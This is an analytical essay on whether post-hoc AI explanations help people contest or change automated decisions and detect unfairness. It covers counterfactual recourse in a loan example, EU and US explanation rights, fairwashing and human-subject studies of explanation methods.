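Researchers who study model internals can reply that fault-finding is the wrong standard for their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly accept this. They criticise explanation methods that promise to be useful to stakeholders, but explicitly exempt research that mainly aims to understand scientifically how these systems work. A biologist who describes how a cell divides has learned something even if no treatment follows for decades, and the same could be true of someone who discovers how a network does arithmetic.

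This is a good reason to continue the research, but it applies only to scientific claims. Zhong and colleagues note that researchers often justify studying models' internals by the need to audit models that might mislead their developers. That is a practical claim, and experiments can test it. Scientific claims also have to be correct. Sparse autoencoders scored almost as well when their features had to stay close to random directions, which is as much of a problem for understanding a model as for repairing it.

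Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on their best results with existing methods. It tried 78 variants, some of which used sparse autoencoders, and gained one or two percentage points in accuracy, mostly within the margin of error. The researchers think larger gains may require substantially new methods that show how a model computes its decisions, not just what information it holds.

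## Whether explanations help people contest or change a decision

A developer who suspects a fault can test the model and change it, but a refused loan applicant usually has only the bank's letter. She needs different information depending on whether she wants to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different decision next time.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a simple formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

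Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by doubling their income and subtracting three times their debt, both in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and debts of €20,000 scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the bank refuses her. She can see why from this calculation and the pass mark. To get a loan next year, she also needs to know what she can change and whether that change will still be enough when she reapplies.

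To contest the refusal, she needs grounds for saying it was wrong. Suppose the bank counted a €10,000 loan that she had already repaid. Her real debt is then 1, her real score is 5, and the bank should have approved her. If the bank wrote that it would have approved her with an income of €50,000, it would be describing the model correctly, since 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4. But she might then look for better-paid work when she only needed to have the record corrected.

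### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations to serve all three goals. They argued that people can act on such an explanation without understanding how the model works, and that companies can provide one without disclosing the model.

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and varies the application. Let x be the applicant's data, x′ an altered version, f(x′) the model's output for the altered version, and y′ the output she wants. The program looks for the x′ that minimises

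λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the real application. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty. If λ is too low, the search stops short of the desired output, so the program repeats the search with higher values of λ until the result is close enough.

For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance between a person's value and the median:

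d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Dividing by the MAD puts features with different ranges on a common scale. This kind of distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

In the loan example, suppose the MAD is 2 for income and 1 for debt. Raising income from 4 to 5 has a distance of 1/2 = 0.5. Lowering debt from 2 to 1.33 would also bring the score to 4, at a distance of 0.67, so the program chooses income. For a rise of Δ, it minimises λ(2Δ − 2)² + Δ/2, which is smallest at

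Δ = 1 − 1/(16λ)

With λ = 1, the suggested rise is €9,375 and the score is 3.875, just short of approval. With λ = 100, the rise is €9,994 and the score is 3.999.

If the program did not divide by the MAD, the distances would be 1 for income and 0.67 for debt, and it would choose debt. The bank would then tell the applicant that it would have approved her with debts of about €13,300. That would lead her to look at the debt figure, where the error is. So whether she finds the error could depend on a technical setting that has nothing to do with her or the model.

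Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and found that their explanations depended heavily on how they measured distance. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance test score of 18.3, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answer included a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. When they scaled the distance by median absolute deviation (MAD), the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

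There is usually more than one valid counterfactual. In the loan example, any combination of income and debt that satisfies 2 × income − 3 × debt = 4 would do. Real models have more features and so more possibilities. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a standard set of German loan applications with 20 features. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals suited to their circumstances, because the smallest change is not always the most useful.

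### When the applicant follows the advice

A counterfactual explanation can be correct and still fail as advice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examine the conditions such advice depends on. The change in the data has to correspond to something the person can do without unwanted effects elsewhere in her life, and the model has to stay the same.

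The first of these assumptions is doubtful for the applicant whose nearest counterfactual is a €10,000 rise. The MAD measures how much incomes differ between people, which is weak evidence of how easily one person can change her own. Because incomes vary widely, a 25% pay rise counts as a small step in the formula. The bank also doesn't know whether this applicant could take a second job or has a parent to look after. Barocas and colleagues point out that the bank would have to learn more about her life to give her better advice, and she may not want it to.

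Changing one feature can also change another. Suppose the applicant would use half of any extra income to pay off debt. A rise of Δ then adds 2Δ to her score through income and 1.5Δ through debt, so she needs a rise of only 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57, or about €5,700. But if she has to borrow €5,000 for a course that leads to the better job, her income will be 5 and her debt 2.5, which gives a score of 2.5, and the bank will refuse her again.

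In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) therefore propose searching for the easiest set of actions instead of the nearest altered application. They use a causal model, which describes how the features affect one another, to work out what each action would do to the rest of the application. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately done without one because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain. One use they had in mind, checking the data for mistakes, also doesn't need a causal model, because if the bank corrects the applicant's debt from 2 to 1, her income stays at 4.

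That is a good defence of simple counterfactuals for contesting a decision, but it doesn't help someone who has to change her circumstances. Causal models don't fully solve her problem either, because Karimi and other colleagues showed in a companion paper that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, and a bank will rarely know them.

Even feasible and complete advice can go out of date. Suppose the applicant spends a year increasing her income to €50,000, and during that year the bank raises its pass mark from 4 to 5. When she reapplies with a score of 4, the bank refuses her, although the explanation was correct when she received it. She would now need an income of €55,000.

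Replacing the whole model can invalidate more of the advice a bank has already given. Bordt and colleagues used a series of decision trees to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German data, then tried them on a logistic regression. Fewer than half worked on the second model, even though both models had made the same decision about the original application. This was a simple experiment, and two versions of the same type of model would probably agree more often.

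The bank could protect the applicant by promising to honour its advice for a year, but it would then sometimes have to lend to people whom its new model rates as too risky. Or it could add a safety margin and tell her to aim for €55,000, which is €5,000 more than she needs if the pass mark doesn't change.

### Delivery riders and an algorithmic fine

Most work on recourse is about calculating advice. There is much less evidence on what affected people do with that advice, and some of the best-known recent evidence concerns whether they accept a decision. *Demystifying AI for the workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,107 gig workers who rode for a large food delivery platform in China. The riders reacted to a fine described in a scenario and did not lose any pay.

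In the scenario, an AI system fined a delivery rider, and the explanation varied in two ways. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo gives examples of the wording. A factual explanation was that the delivery was three minutes late and the rules required a fine, while a counterfactual one was that the rider could have avoided the fine by accepting only orders they could complete on time. A local explanation gave the exact delay for this delivery, 3 minutes and 15 seconds, while a global one was that late deliveries generally lead to fines.

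Riders accepted the decision more readily with counterfactual explanations than with factual ones, and with local explanations than with global ones. Combining the counterfactual and local versions reduced these benefits. A follow-up with a simplified scenario produced the same pattern. Riders who accepted the decision more readily also had a better view of their relations with management.

Yang and colleagues believe that the combined explanation gave riders too much to process. Their summary of the research, *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies), recommends short, practical messages that a rider can take in at a red light. But Dong-A Ilbo reports that riders found the extra information confusing and also considered it unnecessary interference. A message that gives a rider's delay to the second and then adds what they should have done may simply be annoying.

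Acceptance is a poor measure of whether riders can defend themselves, though it is a reasonable goal for a platform. If the restaurant handed over the food late or the app recorded the wrong time, an explanation that makes the rider more willing to accept the fine works against the rider. The counterfactual wording in particular implies that the fine was right and that the rider should have chosen orders more carefully. The exact delay is more useful for a challenge, because the rider can compare it with the time on their own phone.

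To find out whether explanations help people challenge decisions, researchers would have to include both wrong and correct fines and count how many riders object to each kind. A helpful explanation would increase objections to wrong fines more than objections to correct ones.

A rider who spots a mistake also needs someone to report it to. Macquarie University's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers*, a news release on the experiment, describes workers who have no manager or supervisor to appeal to. The EU's directive on platform work addresses this more directly than an explanation can. According to LAB University of Applied Sciences' *Beyond the Black Box*, the directive requires platforms to provide human review of significant decisions, and Finland, for example, must adopt it into national law by December 2026.

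### What the law entitles people to

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that people are entitled to one when a company uses an automated system to assess their credit.

The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, notes that the customer's credit score was good, so being told her score would only have made the refusal more puzzling. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, or properly justified withholding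 it. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the EU court what the company had to do in practice.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes a judgment on what a company must explain to a customer whose credit is assessed automatically. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

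A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access just because a trade secret is involved.

This judgment partly helps the applicant with the repaid loan. If the bank has to tell her that it counted debts of €20,000, she can see that the figure is wrong. For that she needs the data and a clear account of how the bank used them, but not SHAP or a counterfactual. For certain fully automated decisions, the GDPR also entitles people to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision, but it does not entitle them to advice that they can follow or that the bank will honour.

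Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that someone makes on the basis of a system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer has the final word. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, and the industry association Leaseurope notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

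It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. In the summer of 2026, the EU adopted amendments that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems in the annex to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act, but the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not include that right in its list of exceptions.

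Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that the right does not apply before then. Courts may have to settle this.

The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) says explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The article entitles people to an explanation, but it doesn't set up a procedure for reviewing the decision or prescribe an explanation method.

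In the United States, lenders must still state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The bank could therefore tell our applicant that her debts were too high for her income without telling her which debts it had counted.

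If the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her a better way to find the mistake. The bank must tell her which agency supplied the report, and that she can get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate in it. This works only if the mistake about the repaid loan is in the agency's report rather than the bank's own records.

The table compares what these laws offer for each of the applicant's three goals.

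| Law | Knowing why | Contesting | Getting a different decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Which data the company used, and how | Human intervention, for certain fully automated decisions | Possibly, which changes in the data would have altered the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No review procedure in the article itself | No advice required |
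| US credit notices | The principal reasons | Disputing errors in a credit report | No advice required |

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Under all of these laws, the company explains its own decision, at least at first. Bordt and colleagues consider this a basic problem. They distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Developers looking for a fault in their own model are in a cooperative setting, but a refused applicant and her bank are in an adversarial one, because she may use the explanation to challenge the decision and the bank would prefer that she didn't.

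In the worked example, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant either that she needed a higher income or that she needed lower debts. Only the second explanation would make her check the debt figure, so a bank that wants to avoid complaints can give the first.

The bank has a similar choice with SHAP scores, because it can decide which population to compare the applicant with. In an artificial example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared a person with everyone instead of only her own group. This moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other, although the model and its decision stayed the same.

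The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, many counterfactuals for a linear model changed only one feature, but none did for a random forest with a similarly low error rate. An outsider would find it hard to prove that a company had picked an accurate model because of the explanations it produces.

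Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. An outside examiner could check an explanation only by running the model. An examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance for discrimination.

Wachter and colleagues had thought counterfactuals could reconcile the interests of companies and the people affected, because counterfactuals give people something useful without revealing the model. But Bordt and colleagues think the company can pick the explanation that suits it because it reveals so little.

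One could reply to Bordt and colleagues that choosing among true explanations is less serious than giving false ones. Anyone who can run the model on the altered application can check whether a counterfactual is true. That would catch a bank that invented its explanations, but not one that chose the least awkward of many true ones.

Lawmakers could limit this choice by prescribing the explanation method and the comparison population. The bank would still choose the model, but it could influence its explanations only by changing how it makes decisions, which is a more expensive way to avoid complaints.

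Direct testing can also miss errors in an individual applicant's data. An examiner who runs the model on thousands of test cases will not notice that one applicant's file still counts a repaid loan as debt. The model treats the wrong figure as it would a correct one, so it has no fault for the examiner to find. The applicant is the person most likely to recognise the mistake, but she can do so only if the bank shows her the figure. Bordt and colleagues could agree, since showing someone her data doesn't require a post-hoc explanation.

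The applicant would be in a stronger position if the bank let her enter her own figures into its model. She could set her debt to €10,000 and see that the model would have approved her. She would then have a specific mistake to report and proof that it changed the decision. Banks may resist this because it would also make the model easier to game.

Under the EU court's ruling on trade secrets, an authority or court with no stake in the outcome gets to see what the company wants to withhold. But this happens only once there is a dispute. In the Austrian case, two national courts and the EU court had to deal with a contract worth €10 a month, and few people would go that far.

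When society does not want to leave the company any discretion, Bordt and colleagues suggest requiring models that are interpretable by design. With the formula in the worked example, the applicant could calculate every counterfactual herself, so the bank could not choose which ones to show her. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested them when the parties have opposing interests.

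## Whether explanations reveal or reduce unfairness

The applicant whose file still listed a repaid loan could recognise the mistake because it was about her. If the bank's model puts her whole ethnic group at a disadvantage, she is much less likely to notice, because every figure in her own file may be correct.

Researchers claim that explanations let people detect this kind of unfairness, that they make decisions fairer, and that they make decisions feel fairer. Langer and colleagues call detection "epistemic satisfaction" and fairer decisions "substantial satisfaction". A feeling of fairness is neither, because people can feel fairly treated by an unfair system.

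*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles and identifies seven typical claims about how explanations benefit fairness. Three concern detection: explanations help people report unfairness, trace its sources and judge a system. Two are that explanations help people make decisions fairer, either by correcting the model or by applying their own sense of fairness. One concerns how fair people feel a system is. The last is that explanations help achieve "fairness", without specifying the kind. This omission is serious because equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal treatment of similar people are different standards, and a system can meet one while failing another.

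### A postcode that stands in for ethnicity

Suppose a bank scores applicants by taking their income in units of €10,000 and subtracting 1 if they live in the south of the city. It approves anyone who scores at least 3. The model doesn't use ethnicity, but most of ethnic group A live in the north and most of ethnic group B live in the south. Incomes are distributed the same way in both areas and both groups, with 70% of applicants earning at least €30,000 and 40% earning at least €40,000. The bank therefore approves 70% of applicants from the north and 40% from the south.

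| | Approved in the north | Approved in the south | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 280 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Group B | 70 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 230 of 500 (46%) |

One applicant from group B lives in the south and earns the average income of €35,000. Her score is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the bank refuses her. Her score is 0.5 below the average of 3, and the marginal version of SHAP attributes all of that difference to postcode and none to income or ethnicity.

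The score of zero for ethnicity is correct, but anyone who takes it as proof of fairness will miss the 18-percentage-point gap in approval rates. Deck and colleagues found that some researchers treat a low score for a protected attribute, such as ethnicity or sex, as a guarantee of equal approval rates.

Studying this refusal more closely would not reveal the gap, because an applicant from group A with the same income and postcode would get the same refusal and the same scores. To find the gap, somebody has to compare the groups' approval rates, which requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity but not why the model refused any of them.

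The conditional version of SHAP does pick up the connection, because people in group B are more likely to live in the south. If the bank includes ethnicity in the calculation, this applicant gets −0.15 for ethnicity and −0.35 for postcode. The bank refused the otherwise identical applicant from group A for the same reason, but that applicant gets +0.15 for ethnicity and −0.65 for postcode. A regulator could wrongly conclude that the model treats the two applicants differently.

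A high score for a protected attribute isn't proof of unfairness either. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from a standardised test. Some students can afford training and a second attempt, so the same test result can mean different things in different groups. A model that takes group membership into account may be both more accurate and fairer to disadvantaged students, so removing that feature could make things worse for them.

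Companies can also exploit the gap between scores and outcomes. Deck and colleagues cite Dimanov and others, who altered models so that protected attributes appeared less important while the outcomes became more unfair, a practice researchers call "fairwashing".

### Highlighted words and overruled advice

Even when a feature attribution doesn't reveal how a system treats different groups, it can change how people use the system's advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each and was right about eight. Its six mistakes all followed stereotypes, as it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

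One group of participants saw only the recommendations. Another also saw highlighted words from a model that relied on job-related terms, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw the recommendations with highlights from a model that relied on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The two models gave identical recommendations for these biographies, so only the explanations differed.

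Explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, which was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. But they did change how errors were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and male professors 21.9% of the time, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words increased it.

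The gap shrank because people who saw gendered words highlighted were more likely to change a woman's label from teacher to professor, whether or not she was a professor. They also tended to mistake more male professors for teachers. The decisions became fairer by Schoeffer and colleagues' measure, which compares error rates between women and men, but people were no better at recognising the AI's mistakes. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the experiment, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI with gendered highlights than with job-related ones.

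The improvement probably also depended on which biographies were selected. All of the AI's mistakes followed stereotypes, so any push against stereotypes would tend to narrow the gap. If an AI made the opposite mistakes, the same push could widen it.

### Decisions that feel fair

Participants in this experiment also rated the fairness of the AI's procedures from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 with job-related words and 2.54 with gendered words, although the recommendations were the same. Those who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52% of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overruled 31%. But their ratings were unrelated to whether the recommendations they overruled were wrong.

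A company could therefore make an unfair system seem fairer by choosing explanations that include only respectable-looking features. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by John-Mathews which showed that companies have an incentive to do this, because explanations that expose unfairness attract negative feedback. An explanation can also have this effect without concealing anything. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw extra material alongside the basic explanation, such as statistics on the model's accuracy, which can be high overall even if the model discriminates.

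People's sense of fairness also depends on whether they get what they want. In research by Shulner-Tal and colleagues, which Deck and colleagues cite, people tended to regard unfavourable decisions as unfair whatever the explanation. Explanations more reliably make people feel well informed than convince them that the process or outcome is fair, since a clear explanation may reveal something they object to. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should aim to make people consider a system fair only if it is.

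### Telling people about groups

An alternative is to tell people directly how a model treats different groups. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared this with explanations of single predictions. Participants predicted whether applicants on the lending platform Prosper would repay on time. The researchers added either a gender or a university to each profile and trained models to be biased against women or against people who had attended women's colleges. In the second case, the college stood in for gender, as the postcode stood in for ethnicity.

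Participants saw the model's predictions while judging ten applicants, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to them. The researchers then told everyone that the model had scored below 80% on demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get a favourable prediction. In the postcode example, group B's approval rate is 72% of group A's. Some participants who saw applicants' universities also learned which ones were strongly associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

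Explanations alone helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, they made people more likely to accept the biased predictions, which made the decisions less fair.

The information about groups worked better for the hidden bias. People recognised it more often once they knew about the bias and either knew about the universities' links with gender or had explanations. They then gave the disadvantaged group more favourable predictions. So an explanation of a single prediction can help someone who already knows there is a problem to look for. However, the information about groups always came in the second round, when the researchers first mentioned fairness, so some of the improvement may have come from that reminder.

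### Parole decisions with a chart of the AI's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that shows how biased an AI is overall and how much each feature contributes to the bias. To produce such a chart for a real model, they propose measuring the gap between two groups, shuffling one feature's values among all the cases, and measuring the gap again:

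contribution of a feature = original gap − average gap after shuffling

In the postcode example, shuffling the postcodes would bring both groups' approval rates to about 55%. The gap would fall from 18 points to 0, so postcode contributes 18 points. Shuffling incomes would leave the gap at about 18 points, so income contributes nothing. SHAP divided up one applicant's score and did not show the gap.

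The 48 participants were lay people in the United States, split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They decided whether to grant parole to people described by a photograph, name, age, sex, ethnicity, criminal record and current charge. The criminal records came from COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The researchers copied each record across both sexes and both ethnic groups, so that all groups had the same rate of reoffending.

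Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and the chart. The AI was simulated and was right half the time for every group. The charts showed randomly generated levels of bias, high in half of them and low in the other half. The advice therefore contained no real bias for participants to detect, and the experiment could test only whether information about bias changed their own decisions.

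For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between ethnic groups and between the sexes on five measures, including accuracy and the share of people denied parole. All ten gaps were smallest with the chart, and seven differed significantly between the three conditions after correction for multiple tests. The table shows the gaps in accuracy.

| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
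|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap between Black and White candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap between men and women, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The last row gives the average gap for a hypothetical person who has a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, regardless of group. This person is unbiased but will usually get more right in one group than the other by luck, especially with few decisions. Without AI, each participant judged only four Black and four White candidates, so one extra mistake changed the gap by 25 percentage points.

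Apart from small differences, the gaps in accuracy are no larger than luck would produce, and they shrink with more decisions in much the same way as gaps due to luck would. They are therefore not good evidence that the chart made people fairer. Daish and colleagues report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, but this is hard to reconcile with the calculation. They used absolute gaps out of a sensible concern that opposite biases would otherwise cancel out, but absolute gaps also count luck as bias.

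They describe the improvement over unexplained AI advice as marginal in their abstract and significant in their conclusion. They also report that, among people whom participants denied parole, the share who had reoffended rose from 45.3% without AI to 62.8% with the chart. This increase may also be partly due to the number of decisions. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so an average below 50% is surprising for participants who were right 60% of the time. It may come from participants who denied parole to few people or none.

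The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. It lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it disadvantaged 60% of the time. Even if the chart did make people fairer in this experiment, it might not do so with real AI advice or in professional parole decisions.

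### Whether an audit needs explanations

Some researchers consider explanations a necessary part of checking a system for unfairness. Deck and colleagues quote Leslie, who calls understanding how a system works a "precondition" for ensuring its fairness. The usual argument is that equal outcomes can hide an objectionable process. For example, a model might mark women down for their sex and make up for it elsewhere. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) adds that developers have to identify bias before they can correct it. It cites a study that used LIME to find that models predicting juvenile reoffending relied largely on characteristics that don't change.

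Others, including Bordt and colleagues, argue that an auditor who can run the model should test its decisions directly and doesn't need explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) holds that post-hoc methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify its fairness. Deck and colleagues also argue that some kinds of fairness don't require explanations, and point out that a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair.

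Direct measurement is clearly better than explanations for detecting unequal outcomes. But approval rates alone don't show where a gap comes from, whether it is justified, or whether the bank treated a particular applicant wrongly. To correct the gap in the postcode example, an auditor needs to know that postcode causes it. The shuffling method can show this by measuring outcomes repeatedly, so measuring a model's outcomes can also be a way of explaining the model.

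Direct measurement also requires data on group membership. If the bank never recorded its applicants' ethnicity, an auditor can't calculate the two approval rates. A SHAP score of −0.5 for living in the south would give the auditor a reason to find out who lives there, though it would not prove discrimination.

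## How to test whether an explanation method serves its goal

A SHAP score for postcode may prompt an auditor to look for discrimination, but only an experiment can show whether auditors who see such scores find more of it than auditors who don't. Experiments are also needed to test whether explanations help loan officers, developers and refused applicants. Few papers on explanation methods report such experiments.

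### How often researchers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on XAI from Scopus, a database of research publications. Only 253 of them had a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 included some kind of study with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

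The true share is almost certainly higher, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search terms also left out the word "study", so they could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times as high, it would be only 7%. Some of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

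Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the 617 machine learning papers they examined. They used a language model to review the papers without depending on keywords, but checked only 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. An error rate of around 12% matters a great deal when the share is only 11%. The researchers also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they applied the same procedure to two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing, the share was 19% at one and 20% at the other.

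Estimates of the share of papers that include a test on people therefore range from under 1% to about 20%, depending on which papers researchers include and how they look for these tests. By contrast, 77% of the 617 papers presented a new method as their main contribution.

Only four of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had run a user study to check explanations. Fifteen (44.1%) said that explanations had helped them significantly, and fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, but these two groups may not overlap. Eighteen had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Since 24 of the 34 worked in academia and only six in industry, the survey is a poor guide to practice in banks or hospitals.

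### Real decisions, simplified tasks and computed scores

Human studies are scarce partly because they are slow and expensive. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble the setting where the explanation will be used.

| Level | Participants and task | In the loan case |
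|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users do the real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task | Online workers predict the model's decisions about invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | No participants | A program counts the features in each explanation |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider application-grounded tests the strongest evidence because they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose. They recommend comparing the method with explanations written by people. If a colleague's note helps a loan officer more than a list of SHAP scores does, the SHAP explanations could still be much better. Doshi-Velez and Kim think tests without people are suitable when earlier experiments have shown that a type of explanation works, when a method is still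 immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Tests that don't use the real task are useful only if their results predict what happens in it. For example, counting the features in an explanation is informative if shorter explanations lead to better loan decisions, which researchers have to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to discover which tasks are similar and which methods to try on a new one. But filling each cell would require an experiment in a real application.

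Moshkovitz and colleagues propose, more modestly, that before researchers use a computed score to compare methods for a particular task, they test whether methods with better scores help people more at that task. Such a test would have been worthwhile for heatmaps, since in the image experiments by Colin and colleagues, faithfulness scores poorly predicted where heatmaps failed.

### Proxy tasks and satisfaction ratings

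A simplified task can favour the wrong explanation even when people take part. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a proxy task with the real decision it stood in for. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

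In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, people made the decision themselves, and some saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet the decision makers recognised the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar meals. A company that asked them which explanation they liked would therefore have chosen the ingredient lists, and they would have missed more of the AI's mistakes.

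Buçinca and colleagues suspect that proxy tasks mislead because they make people study the AI, whereas someone making a decision can ignore the explanation. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in that people in the proxy task learned the true fat content of each meal, while the decision makers had to estimate it. The researchers also found that asking people to think aloud while they decide may make them think harder than usual.

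One experiment on meals doesn't show that proxy tasks, such as predicting a model's decisions, always mislead. A debt adviser who wants to foresee which clients a bank will refuse needs to make exactly those predictions. But in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that a loan officer deciding when to overrule the model needs to know when it is uncertain, which a prediction test doesn't measure. They suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether an output is uncertain, then comparing their answers with the model's actual uncertainty.

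Liao and colleagues also asked 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers to rate how important 12 properties of an explanation were for different purposes, on a scale from 1 to 5. For auditing a model, faithfulness ranked first (4.66) and completeness third (4.28). For making decisions with AI advice, communicating uncertainty ranked first (4.31) and completeness tenth (3.34). These ratings can help researchers decide what to measure, but they are opinions about what would help, and the meal experiment suggests that people may do better with something other than what they rate as important.

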